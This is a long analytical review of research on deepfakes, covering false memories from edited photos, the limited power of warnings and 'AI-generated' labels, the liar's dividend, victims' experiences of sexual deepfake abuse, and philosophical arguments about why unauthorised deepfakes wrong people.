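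Altering a picture that people have already seen has a clearer effect. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) had 200 Americans look through 24 photographs for two minutes, then play Pac-Man for two minutes. The participants then saw a second set labelled "AI-enhanced image". One group of 50 saw the same photographs again, a second saw edited versions, a third saw the originals turned into five-second videos, and a fourth saw videos of the edited versions. The edits affected 12 of the 24 pictures and changed details such as a woman's expression, a runner's ethnicity or the number of military vehicles. Finally, participants answered questions about the originals, such as whether a bride had been smiling, while looking at a copy with that detail masked.

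The control group, who saw the unedited photographs twice, gave false answers 18.9% of the time. Edited photographs raised the rate by 12.5 percentage points to 31.4%, and videos of them raised it by 19.8 points to 38.7%. Ordinary mistakes therefore probably account for about three fifths of the false answers after edited photographs and half of those after the videos. After videos of unedited photographs, the rate was 23.7%, not significantly above the control group's, so the false detail mattered more than the movement. People who saw videos of edited photographs were also about 19% more confident in their false memories than the control group was in its own.

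The participants remembered the picture but confused its two versions, rather than inventing an event. The label did not prevent this, perhaps because it did not identify the altered detail. The test was also hard because participants had about five seconds for each photograph and no reason to care about any of them.

The sequence resembles that of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest photograph. Some people will have seen Kristi Noem's version first and the White House's version, with tears, half an hour later. Edits to people produced more false memories than any other type of edit, 45.3% in the group that saw edited videos. A viewer who saw both photographs could quite easily remember her crying, even after reading that she had not.

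### What carries over to private individuals

Nearly all of these experiments used famous politicians, whom viewers had known about for years. A simple averaging model shows why that matters. Suppose a viewer's opinion of someone is the average of everything they have seen of that person, each item scored out of 10. If they have seen Pelosi 50 times, with an average score of 6, and then see a fake that scores 1, their opinion becomes

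(50 × 6 + 1) / 51 ≈ 5.9

If they have met a new neighbour once, and that meeting also scored 6, the same fake lowers their opinion to (6 + 1) / 2 = 3.5. If they have never met her, their opinion depends on the fake alone. People don't weigh every item equally, but most will have far less to set against a fake of a stranger. The damage may also last longer, because an employer who rejects an applicant over a fake picture may never see her again, whereas Pelosi was back in the news the next day.

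Viewers also can't tell when a stranger is acting out of character. In a second experiment by Barari and colleagues, 89% of participants recognised a deepfake of Donald Trump resigning, but only 21% recognised one of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about tax. Viewers doubted the Pelosi video largely because of what she said in it. They would have had no such clue with a woman they had never heard of, and no newspaper would have published a fact-check.

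In a survey experiment with 1,904 Americans, sexually explicit deepfakes of a fictitious politician lowered ratings of trustworthiness, competence and leadership, and made people less willing to vote for the person. Participants had no earlier opinion of the politician. Employers and landlords also judge strangers on some of the same qualities, so a similar effect on private individuals is likely. Its size is unknown, because participants lost nothing by marking down a fictitious candidate, whereas an employer who turns away a good applicant loses a good worker.

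The opinions that matter most to a private individual are usually those of people who already know her. Like Pelosi's supporters, these people start with a good opinion, which leaves the most room for it to fall. But they have also seen her many times, which protects her according to the averaging model, and they can ask her whether the picture is real.

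## Whether warnings undo the effect, and when real footage is doubted

Petrova reports that the fact-check failed to restore Nancy Pelosi's reputation, but people saw it only after watching the fake. A warning before the video should work better, because viewers would know from the start that the person never said the words. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested such warnings in three experiments with faked confessions, reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. The warning removed much of the fake's influence but not all, even among people who believed the warning.

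### Confessions that viewers knew were fake

In the first two experiments, Americans read a short introduction to John Carter, a fictional local official. They then watched a one-minute video, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, in which he admitted taking a bribe. An actor played the scene, and for the fake version the researchers swapped in another actor's face. Some participants first read a specific warning that this video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group watched the unaltered scene with slot-machine noise covering the incriminating words. Everyone rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

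Experiment 1 had 175 participants in two groups. Those who read the warning and watched the fake gave an average rating of 0.87, against −0.40 in the control group. Experiment 2 had 275 participants and added groups who saw the fake without a warning and groups who saw the unaltered confession. It also added a general warning, "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". The table gives the average guilt ratings in Experiment 2 and, in brackets, the share of people who called Carter guilty because of the video.

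| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake confession | 2.14 (86.5%) | 0.73 (62.5%) | 0.62 (47.1%) |
| Unaltered confession | 2.18 (89.7%) | 1.49 (82.1%) | 1.29 (65.8%) |

The control group averaged −0.29, so the fake without a warning raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points. The specific warning lowered it by 1.52, which means that it removed

(2.14 − 0.62) / (2.14 − (−0.29)) = 1.52 / 2.43 ≈ 63%

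of the effect. The remaining 0.91 points come from comparing 34 warned people with 48 in the control group, and the 95% range runs from about 0.2 to 1.6. The experiment is therefore good evidence that some influence survived the warning, but a poor guide to how much.

The video still influenced people who believed the warning. In Experiment 1, the 52 people who read the warning and agreed that the video was a deepfake gave an average rating of 0.87, the same as the whole warned group. More than half of them (28) called Carter guilty and cited what he said in the video. In Experiment 2, the 47 people who read either warning and recognised the fake averaged 0.43, still clearly above the control group.

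Experiment 3 used a less serious offence and 223 British participants. A fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, admitted to her followers that someone had seen her eating meat. The researchers generated the fake with software trained on a three-minute recording of the actress. People who read the specific warning gave an average rating of 1.04, compared with 2.00 for people who saw the unaltered video without a warning. Of the 30 who accepted that the video was fake, half still relied on it to conclude that she had eaten meat.

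Clark and Lewandowsky raise a serious doubt about their own results. Carter doesn't exist, so participants had to imagine that he was real and that someone had made a fake video of him. Anyone who lost track of this may have judged him like a film character, whom audiences call guilty even though an actor plays him. The participants' written explanations showed no sign of this confusion, but Clark and Lewandowsky can't rule it out.

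The attention check may also have inflated the results. In the first two experiments, the researchers excluded 78 people who failed it. To pass, those who had heard the confession had to recall where Carter said the money was hidden. Someone who stopped listening because the video was fake would be more likely to fail, so the exclusions may have removed some of the people on whom the warning worked best.

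### A fake witness against someone else

A deepfake can also harm a person who never appears in it. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) gave 1,250 British participants an account of a fictional hit-and-run that included a comment from a local politician, Christian Whittaker. All but the control group then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a woman claimed to have seen Whittaker drive away from the crash. Half of the viewers first read a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false".

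The warning lowered ratings of Whittaker's guilt, but they stayed significantly higher than ratings from people who had seen no video. This is firmer evidence than the John Carter experiments offer, because each group had about 250 people, though Whittaker was also fictional.

Spearing and colleagues also varied the witness's accent. British participants found the video more reliable when she had an Indian accent than when she had a British one, were less likely to think it fake and gave higher guilt ratings. The researchers had expected participants to trust her less with the Indian accent, as earlier research on accents would suggest. They suggest that people hear the faults in a synthetic voice more easily when they know the accent well. If so, a fake may do more damage among people who don't share the accent of the person it imitates.

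A second experiment, with another 1,250 people, tested whether discrediting the witness would make the warning more effective. A voiceover introduced her either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with convictions for fraud. Viewers gave lower guilt ratings after hearing about the fraud, but the warning made less difference in that group, probably because the video had less influence to begin with. Together, the warning and the bad reputation removed only about half of the effect the doctor's accusation had without a warning.

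The published figures imply that people who had read the warning still gave more weight to the doctor than to the fraudster. Logically, the doctor's reputation shouldn't have mattered, since she never spoke the words. These viewers seem to have kept judging the testimony by the witness's character even after learning that software had produced it.

### Why a false claim outlives the warning

Psychologists usually study continued influence by telling people a story and later correcting part of it. A common explanation for the effect is that people build a mental model of what happened and who caused it. A correction that removes the culprit leaves a gap in the model. People find the gap uncomfortable and may fill it with the original culprit because they have no other, even though they know that the information is unreliable.

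This explanation fits the Whittaker experiments well, because participants had read about an injured mother and a driver who fled, and the fake witness supplied the only suspect. If it is right, naming a more plausible driver should help more than a sterner warning, but Spearing and colleagues did not test that. It may also help explain why the fact-checks in Dan's experiment undid so much of the damage, since an article, unlike a one-line warning, has room to explain what really happened.

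The explanation fits the bribery confession less well. Nobody had reported missing money before the video, so participants who disregarded it had no unexplained event to account for. Participants' written answers suggest another reason, which is that they trusted their own eyes more than an anonymous notice. In Experiment 2, 28 of the 34 people who saw the specific warning and the fake agreed that it was a deepfake, but only 12 of them mentioned the warning as a reason, while 20 mentioned something in the video, such as a visual flaw. Someone who judges a video that way may notice a strange edge around the face and still find the confession sincere.

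People may also be bad at ignoring what they have heard. Clark and Lewandowsky cite research showing that inadmissible evidence can still influence jurors' verdicts after a judge has told them to disregard it. Unlike jurors, people scrolling through a feed have no judge explaining what to disregard and no duty to disregard it.

### "AI-generated" or "misleading"

Most labels online are less forceful than the warnings in these experiments, which appeared alone on the screen before the video. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested small banners below social media posts. Each of 7,579 Americans saw one post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some saw the post without a label, and others saw it with a label in one of several wordings.

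| Label | Experiment | Change in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 1 | −0.14 |
| Manipulated | 1 | −0.27 |
| False | 1 | −0.23 |
| AI-generated | 2 | About −0.23 |
| Misleading | 2 | About −0.21 |
| Misleading and AI-generated | 2 | −0.34 |

The two approximate figures are calculated from the published averages. All the labels lowered belief in the post's claim. The combined label lowered it most, though by less than the sum of its parts, and would move a person from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 37th. The ranking of the other labels is less certain. In the first experiment, "manipulated" clearly lowered belief more than "AI-generated", but in the second, the plain "AI-generated" label worked about as well as "misleading".

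The wording mattered more for what people said they would do. The "AI-generated" label did not significantly change willingness to share, like or comment on the post in either experiment. In the first experiment, the three labels that didn't mention AI reduced willingness to share and like it. The effects are probably smaller in a busy feed, because the survey measured only intentions and some participants said they had missed the banner at first.

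A label describing how an image was made doesn't show whether the accompanying claim is true. A news site may illustrate an accurate story with a synthetic picture, and a genuine photograph may carry a false caption. The altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest added fake tears to a real event. An "AI-generated" label would have given viewers a reason for suspicion without identifying what was false, and someone could reasonably have concluded that she was never arrested.

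People nonetheless take such labels to mean that the claim is false. Wittenberg and colleagues cite research in which readers rated news headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false, because they assumed that AI had made up the whole story. Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading images in their own experiments, so they can't show how much the label would harm an accurate post. A label such as "the tears in this photograph are false" would avoid the problem, but someone has to investigate each picture before writing it. Software can attach "AI-generated" automatically, which is presumably why platforms prefer it and why laws on labelling mostly require nothing more.

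Partial labelling may also lead viewers to take unlabelled pictures as authentic. By the estimates given earlier, if X had labelled every picture that the detector in the Canadian election study flagged, about 1.5% of the unlabelled pictures would have been synthetic, compared with about 6.6% of all the pictures. Viewers would have had reason to trust the unlabelled pictures somewhat more, but not to assume that anyone had checked them.

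### A lesson that worked for a day

Training can help people recognise fakes that nobody has labelled. Geissler and colleagues tested five short lessons. The most successful explained five kinds of error, with an example picture for each: wrong hands, overly perfect skin, objects that couldn't work, impossible shadows or reflections, and scenes that make no cultural sense, such as the Pope in a fashionable puffer jacket. People who took this lesson recognised 74.3% of synthetic images, while people who had no lesson recognised 61.3%. The same advice without pictures raised the figure to 68.8%. The other three lessons (a game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how image generators work) made no significant difference.

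People may have improved partly because they became more willing to call pictures fake. Those who took the illustrated lesson correctly accepted 80.0% of genuine images, compared with 84.0% for those who had no lesson. The team's test could not confirm or rule out a small loss of trust, so the team was too confident in concluding that the lessons did not increase scepticism. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from these averages, rose from about 1.3 to 1.5, a smaller improvement than one might infer from the 13-point gain.

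Two weeks later, the group with the illustrated lesson recognised 68.4% of the fakes, compared with 63.5% for the group without a lesson. The difference was no longer statistically significant, but nearly a third of participants had dropped out by then, so the study could have missed a small lasting benefit. The lesson might need repeating, and it would need updating because better generators make fewer of these errors. It would help least with partly altered photographs, where the hands, shadows and setting can all be genuine.

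### How warnings affect genuine footage

In the John Carter experiment, the general warning reduced the influence of the fake video almost as much as the specific warning did, but it also lowered the guilt rating for the unaltered confession from 2.18 to 1.49. People relied less on the real confession even though the warning did not make them more likely to think that either video was a deepfake.

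The general warning lowered the rating for the fake by 1.41 points and for the unaltered video by 0.69, but this difference could be due to chance, so it isn't clear evidence that the warning helped people tell them apart. Even with the warning, 82.1% still called Carter guilty because of the genuine confession. A little caution about a single anonymous video may be sensible, but a general warning gives people no way to know which videos to doubt. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend not using such warnings at all. Spearing and colleagues, reviewing earlier studies, also report that general warnings do little or nothing to help people detect deepfakes and often reduce trust in all content.

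A politician's vague accusation can have a similar effect. After riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign political leaders of amplifying AI-generated images of the unrest, but did not say which images he meant. In *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, a commentary that cites the news agency AFP, Popular AI (2026) objects that this leaves authentic recordings open to doubt as well. Macron may have been right that fakes were circulating, but people who saw genuine footage of the riots could not tell whether he was referring to it.

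Specific warnings, too, can reduce trust in material they weren't about. In Spearing and colleagues' second experiment, people who had read the warning also trusted the voiceover less, although the voiceover was only meant to identify the witness. Specific warnings can also be false. In the bribery experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky told one group that the unaltered video confession was a deepfake. This one-sentence warning, attributed to an unnamed source, lowered the guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.29. The same false warning had a smaller effect in the vegan experiment, and that effect was not statistically significant.

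### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend occurs when a person incriminated by genuine evidence calls it fake, some of the audience becomes less sure that it is real, and the person keeps support they would otherwise have lost.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested this in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented response in which the politician claimed the story was misinformation. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can be sure what is true any more. In the other, the politician blamed political opponents, which gave supporters a reason to support the politician.

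Both versions raised support for the politician when people had read about the scandal. Across four of the experiments, the appeal to uncertainty raised it by 0.17 standard deviations and the attack on opponents by 0.21, compared with saying nothing. In the first experiment, 44% of readers opposed the politician when there was no response, compared with 32% to 34% after a false denial. Even people from the other party became somewhat more favourable, which is surprising for a message that accused their own side of inventing the story.

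The denials mostly failed when the remark was on video. In two experiments, some participants watched the politician make the remark, and claiming that the video was a deepfake did not significantly raise support in three of four comparisons. The exception came in November 2022, just after the midterm elections, when the denial that attacked opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people had heard more about deepfakes by then, or that the election had strengthened party loyalties. A difference between the two samples could also explain the result.

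The text and video cases differed in more than the medium. The politician only had to say that the story was false when responding to text, but had to claim that someone had made a deepfake when responding to video. That is a bigger claim and may be less believable for that reason alone.

The evidence for the third step, doubt, is weaker than for the fourth. In most of the experiments, the denials raised support for the politician without measurably reducing belief in the scandal. In the last experiment, participants were asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44% to about 36%. Some people probably changed their minds about the facts. Others may have liked a politician who fought back, or welcomed an excuse to stay loyal. The denials did not reduce general trust in the media compared with saying nothing, though trust was already so low that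 it had little room to fall.

It is also unclear how much of the dividend depends on fake media. Politicians denied scandals long before deepfakes existed, and one of the experiments compared a claim of misinformation with a plain denial and an apology. The claim of misinformation did better than the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but its 0.06 advantage over the plain denial was not significant. A politician who says "that's a deepfake" may therefore gain little more than one who says "I never said that". Schiff and colleagues point out that plain denials may themselves have become more believable now that people have heard of fakes, but their experiment can't show that.

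### A newer test with video

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find a liar's dividend for video. In early 2024, they showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their speech, and asked them to imagine finding it online with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read the false claim rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 among those who read the apology.

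These differences look large beside the earlier results, but some of the gap must come from the damage done by the apology, which confirmed that the politician was drunk at work. The experiment can't show how much the lie helped because it had no group that read no response. Grohmann and colleagues attribute only 0.20 of the total difference of 1.22 points, about a sixth, to people thinking that the video was manipulated.

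The experiment shows more directly how easily people doubted genuine footage. After the deepfake claim, they rated one video at 5.21 and the other at 4.12 on a scale where 4 meant undecided and 7 meant technically manipulated. Even after the subject apologized and admitted the video was real, the ratings were 4.09 and 3.32, so some viewers still suspected manipulation.

Grohmann and colleagues note that half of the videos in the American experiments were somewhat familiar to participants, which may have made them harder to deny. Most of their German participants had never heard of the politicians and had no other information to compare with the video. The two sets of results are compatible if false claims of fakery work best on footage people haven't seen before. The German study's later date may also matter, since by 2024 people who followed the news had seen realistic fakes.

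Outside the laboratory, dismissing a real recording as fake can fail badly. In July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that AI had produced a leaked recording of a private conversation. Later investigations found the recording authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) classified 105 of the most-liked comments under Ardol's statement and found that 91.4% expressed distrust of it and 1.9% accepted it. Many commenters argued that AI could not have imitated the inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices. Others said they had long known what kind of man he was.

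Popular comments are a poor sample of public opinion, and people who believed Ardol may have kept quiet. The commenters' reasons are also less reassuring than the result. An argument about what AI could not do in 2023 gets weaker every year. Judging a recording by the speaker's reputation works only when the reputation is deserved, so a well-liked politician could get away with a lie. Mohamed also examined comments on a post that shared an actual deepfake, a voice recording of Sudan's army chief. Of these comments, 82.1% expressed distrust of the recording or of the post's story about it. Some of these commenters accepted the recording as genuine and objected only to the story. Only about a tenth of the reasons given for distrust concerned AI, while more than a third concerned the person who had posted the recording.

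### When the evidence belongs to an ordinary person

The experiments measure how a denial affects the politician who makes it, not the person whose evidence the politician denies, who may be a victim or a bystander with a phone. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a study of evidence before the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a state that calls footage of mistreated detainees fabricated. Even if the judges don't accept the claim, it can delay the case, force both sides to pay for experts and reduce the weight of the footage. It also gives the state's supporters something to repeat in public.

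In civil cases, too, doubts about real recordings hurt some people more than others. According to OnlySky's *AI ushers in the post-truth era of politics*, plaintiffs in a lawsuit over Tesla's self-driving software relied on public statements by Elon Musk, and his lawyers responded by suggesting that the statements were deepfakes. Musk has made so many public appearances that other recordings and witnesses can usually confirm what he said. A tenant who recorded a landlord's threat in a stairwell has only that recording and perhaps no witness to confirm it.

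One proposed remedy is for cameras and publishers to attach a digital signature, a code that proves where a recording came from and that nobody has changed it since. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a probability, which shows how this remedy could hurt people without such a camera. Let p be the share of recordings that are fake, s the share of fakes that a detector catches, f the share of genuine recordings that it wrongly flags, and q the share of genuine recordings that carry a signature. If fakers can't forge signatures, the chance that an unsigned recording is fake even though the detector has passed it is

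p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − f)]

Suppose 5% of recordings are fake and none of the fakes carry a digital signature. A detector catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. If nobody uses signatures, a recording that the detector doesn't flag has about a 1% chance of being fake. If 90% of genuine recordings are signed, the chance rises to about 10% for an unsigned one. A landlord who calls a tenant's genuine recording fake then has a better argument, because most genuine recordings are signed and this one isn't. This would mostly harm people with old phones and people who removed the signature to protect their identity.

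The calculation treats all unsigned recordings alike, but a court would also consider evidence beyond the file. The White House could hardly have called the video by Levy Armstrong's husband a fake, because a cabinet secretary had already published a photograph that matched it. Most people who film something an official or employer wants to deny can't count on the other side to publish matching evidence.

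## What happens to the person depicted

A woman whose face appears in a fake sex video has to prove that she didn't do what it shows, and often her word is her only evidence.

Researchers have interviewed few people in her position. *The harm of deepfakes*, a review based on a literature search in April 2025, found two studies of victims of sexual deepfakes. One combined a survey of 6,109 adults with interviews of 75 victims in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The review describes all 75 as deepfake victims but adds that none of the men mentioned a deepfake, so some of the 75 had presumably been abused with genuine images instead. The other study, by Rousay, surveyed 59 people from an online community for victims and included five interviews.

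*There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account, based on interviews with 11 women and four men in Australia in June 2024. A recruitment company found them through its database. Nine said that someone had made a sexual deepfake of them, eight said that someone had shared one, and others had faced threats. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) uses the same interviews and ten more with people who had made such images. The accounts of 15 volunteers can show what happens to victims, but not how often it happens.

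### From discovery to lasting fear

Most of the 15 learned of the images from the maker or from friends and family. A stranger emailed Poppy (all the names are pseudonyms) a link to a website that showed a picture of her. Taylor was at work when people began messaging her about an account in her name on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content. The account mixed her real photographs with pictures of her face on another woman's naked body. Other victims may never find out. One of the makers, John, said he and his friends hadn't thought much about the woman's side because they assumed the pictures would never get back to her.

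People who made the images mostly sent them privately to the victim, to her friends and relatives, or to friends of their own. Jesse sent pictures of a former partner to WhatsApp groups at the workplace they shared and to a group that included her adult daughter. Kim lives in a small town, and her mother started getting messages there.

Taylor told a manager who had followed the fake account that it wasn't hers, and he replied that he had thought it was a side hustle. Stella's former partner sent her the images and insisted that they showed her. She dreaded having to explain herself to a male police officer, and couldn't see how the police would establish that the body was not hers.

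Flynn and colleagues regard this burden of proof as a harm that distinguishes deepfakes from abuse with genuine images. They compared their interviews with published research, not with a second group of victims, so they can show that the harms differ but not that deepfakes hurt more. A woman in a deepfake can at least truthfully deny that it is real, but she may have to repeat the denial to everyone who hears of the picture, and each time she risks drawing attention to it.

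Getting a picture deleted did not end victims' worry. Ashanti wanted to know that hers was completely gone, which nobody could promise once other people had received it. For Kim, not knowing who had seen the image was as bad as the image itself. Flynn and colleagues compare this to continuous traumatic stress, a concept psychologists developed for people living amid political violence, whose fear is a reasonable response to an ongoing danger. With deepfakes the danger is also harder to remove, because someone can make a new picture from the same original photograph even after every copy of the old one is gone.

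*Technology‐Facilitated Sexual Abuse and Exploitation of Children Is Everyone's Problem*, a review of research on children, reports that victims of abuse involving genuine images fear strangers will recognise them, and suggests that children recognisable in deepfakes may feel the same. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) reports that people have also used AI to make new images of children whose abuse had already been photographed, which may distort survivors' memories of what happened to them. It adds that nobody yet knows whether synthetic images cause a distinct pattern of trauma.

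### Health, work and relationships

The Australian interviewees described anxiety, depression and shame, and Stella drank heavily. Rousay's five interviewees reported insomnia, vomiting, nightmares, intrusive memories of the images and being unable to work, and one reported a suicide attempt. Rousay found participants through a community for victims, which people with severe symptoms are probably more likely to join. Flynn and colleagues warn that their own study may have the opposite bias, because the worst affected may not want to talk to a researcher.

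Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) describes a larger survey, led by RMIT University in Melbourne, of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. Of the roughly 500 who had experienced such abuse, almost 87% reported at least one effect on their health, relationships, work or finances. The sampling error is only about 3 percentage points, but "at least one effect" could mean anything from a bad week to a lost career. Men reported the abuse more than twice as often as women, but women reported worse effects, including fear for their safety.

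Most of the evidence about work concerns what victims fear. Ashanti worried that an employer's background check would turn up the picture, and Kim, who works with children, feared that someone would report her as unsuitable. Bariach and colleagues cite earlier research in which private individuals suffered at work and when looking for jobs after appearing in sexual deepfakes. Nobody has measured how many people this happens to, and it would be hard to do because rejected applicants seldom learn the reason.

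Classmates may not take the harm seriously. In Thorn's survey of young Americans, 84% considered deepfake nudes harmful, most often because of emotional distress or damage to reputation. The other 16% thought the images were "not real" and so not serious.

*Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* is based on interviews with 15 women, not all of whom had appeared in a deepfake. One had used an app to make playful videos of herself kissing and hugging a boyfriend. After they broke up and she married, he sent the videos to her husband, and she was terrified of a divorce. She had agreed to make the videos but not to have them used this way. Another woman said she wouldn't know how to explain a sexual deepfake to her parents, because she couldn't discuss sex with them at all. In Australia, Paige linked being single for a long time to the suspicion she now feels when anyone wants a photograph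 of her.

Four of the Australians had experienced extortion. Zainab had a friendly video call with a woman she had met on Facebook, and then received sexual deepfakes of herself with a demand for money. Lincoln refused to pay, and the blackmailer sent an image to at least one of his friends. Neither had sent anyone a nude picture, so the usual advice never to do so would not have protected them. In Thorn's *New data reveals the devastating toll of sextortion on kids* (2025), one in seven young people who had faced sexual extortion as minors said they had harmed themselves because of it. That figure also covers extortion with genuine images.

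Kim also received threats that someone would come to her workplace and kill her mother. Flynn and colleagues note that research on genuine images has found stalking and harassment to be a particular risk when the abuser also publishes the victim's personal details.

Many victims tell nobody. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) reports that studies of image abuse in general commonly find victims reluctant to disclose or report it. It also notes that the abusers are most often current or former partners, whom victims may have other reasons to fear.

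### Withdrawal from public life

Several of the Australians withdrew from social life. Kim left social media and group chats and became anxious about being in a room with people. Stella now sends photos only to close friends and family. A politician or journalist who did the same would have trouble doing her job, so many people fear that sexual deepfakes will drive women out of public life.

The studies of politicians measure exposure to deepfakes but not withdrawal. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) audited 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union and found 138 women (one in 14) and nine men (about one in 500) "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) then searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 46 of the women (roughly one in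 six) and four of the men.

"Associated" here covers more than appearing in a deepfake. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online, or about one woman in 35. Another 22 had their biography or portrait shown beside a link to a "nudifier" app. Many of the other results were leftover search entries, some of which may never have led to a picture. The one-in-six figure is therefore better evidence of how widely these sites use women politicians' names than of how many deepfakes exist.

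The audits cover only sitting members, so they also leave out women who resigned or decided not to stand, and they can't show whether deepfakes deter women from politics. Interviews with former members and would-be candidates might show this, although few people leave politics for a single reason.

The clearest account of someone losing a public role is that of Riya (a pseudonym), a 23-year-old student at a university in Rajshahi, Bangladesh, who was active and outspoken in several voluntary student organisations. Some of her peers circulated sexual images with her face in them, and the images soon reached friends and relatives. She came under pressure to resign from all the organisations, and her mother told her to give up her studies and leave campus. She wanted legal help but feared that a complaint would attract the press and provoke retaliation.

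Other women have spoken out. Tech Times UK's *I Felt Utterly Degraded* (2026) reports that the British broadcaster Narinder Kaur has described more than 20 pornographic deepfakes of her that circulated on X. She had gone to the police repeatedly, and the abuse had also affected her family.

### How private and public targets differ

No study has compared how deepfakes affect private individuals and public figures, so the contrasts below are partly inference.

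| | Private individual | Public figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to answer publicly | Has to tell people one at a time, including some who had not heard of the image | Can reach much of the audience at once, but spreads the story by doing so |
| Audience's familiarity | Strangers have nothing to compare the image with | Many viewers know the person's voice, views and past conduct |
| Access to lawyers and platforms | Usually files reports alone | May have staff, lawyers or a party to help |
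| Whether viewers know the person offline | Often family, colleagues or classmates | Mostly strangers, though relatives may see it too |

The first two advantages of fame help most against a false speech or a false confession and less against a sexualised edit, because viewers who know a politician's opinions don't know what her body looks like, and a denial doesn't undo the humiliation. Fame also doesn't guarantee effective help. Kaur's reports to the police did not end the abuse, and Shultz found that Google still listed 47 records from a deepfake site more than a month after the authorities seized its domain.

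The last contrast probably matters most to a private person. At work or at dinner, she has to face people who have seen the picture. Some may ask her about it, and others may shun her. A public figure also has colleagues and a family, so she can suffer this too. She may also have to deal with thousands of strangers, some of whom may know where she works.

### What is wrong when nobody is hurt

About 13% of the victims in the RMIT survey reported no effect on their lives, and many of the women depicted in deepfakes on 4chan will never know the images exist. Whether these people have been wronged depends on whether a deepfake is wrong only because of its effects on the person depicted.

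According to the harm-based account, an act is wrong only if it harms somebody, so a harmless deepfake wrongs nobody. Deepfakes are wrong, on this account, when they cause distress, lead to people losing their jobs, ruin reputations or spread false beliefs. Kirkpatrick presents this as the dominant view and cites Chesney and Citron, among others, for the harms. But a person can list harms without believing that only harm can make a deepfake wrong.

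Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, add three kinds of harm that the usual lists miss. They call one of them virtual domination. A sexual deepfake makes a particular woman appear to do whatever its maker orders, without her consent, and so wrongs her by treating her as a toy with no will of her own.

The person depicted can also suffer illocutionary harm. Rini and Cohen argue that forcing someone to speak damages them as a speaker, in addition to any distress or loss of reputation. A deepfake can force the person to respond even if hardly anyone believes it. They illustrate this with a legend, almost certainly untrue, in which Lyndon Johnson wants to spread a rumour that an opponent has sex with pigs. Johnson doesn't expect voters to believe the rumour, but he wants to make his opponent deny it.

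The most speculative of the three is "panoptic gaslighting". People's sense of who they are depends on their memories, and video can override memory. In one experiment that Rini and Cohen cite, people who saw faked footage of themselves cheating in a gambling game were willing to sign false confessions. A long series of slightly altered videos might therefore make someone doubt their memory altogether. Stella's former partner tried something cruder, but she knew the body wasn't hers.

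Rini and Cohen accept that most of these harms were already possible through means such as rumours and forged letters, but they argue that deepfakes put them within reach of jealous colleagues and bored teenagers.

Kirkpatrick argues that a deepfake can be wrong without any harm at all:

1. Some acts wrong people without harming them. A trespasser who damages nothing still wrongs the owner.
2. This is because people have an interest in deciding what others may do with what is theirs, and that authority matters for its own sake.
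3. People have such an interest in their own faces and voices, since each person should be the only source of the actions that appear as theirs.
4. An unauthorised deepfake uses someone's face or voice to produce actions they never chose.
5. It therefore wrongs that person, whether or not harm follows.

Kirkpatrick argues that a deepfake can wrong the person depicted without showing anything false. In an imagined case, someone recreates a pornographic actor's real scene frame by frame, with a body double and a face swap. The result shows nothing that the actor didn't do in public, but Kirkpatrick holds that it still wrongs the actor, much as forging a man's signature on a cheque wrongs him even if he owed the money.

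### Three test cases

Suppose a man makes a pornographic deepfake from pictures that a woman put online, using technology that guarantees nobody else will ever find out. Kirkpatrick takes this case from the philosopher Carl Öhman. On the harm-based account, the man has done nothing wrong. Defenders of that account can reply that real files leak, so making a deepfake is reckless, like driving drunk without hitting anyone. This reply explains what is wrong with almost every real case, but not why many people still object when a leak is impossible.

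Of Rini and Cohen's three harms, only virtual domination could explain that objection, because the other two require the woman to find out. But if a woman can be dominated without being affected, a private sexual fantasy might be wrong too. Kirkpatrick answers that a fantasy stays in the mind, whereas a deepfake is an object made from her likeness. This answer is weakened by Kirkpatrick's view that a hobbyist may paint a realistic portrait from a photograph. A skilled painter could produce the same pornographic picture by hand, and the woman would have just as much reason to object. Kirkpatrick concedes that people's intuitions about private deepfakes differ and calls the result a stalemate.

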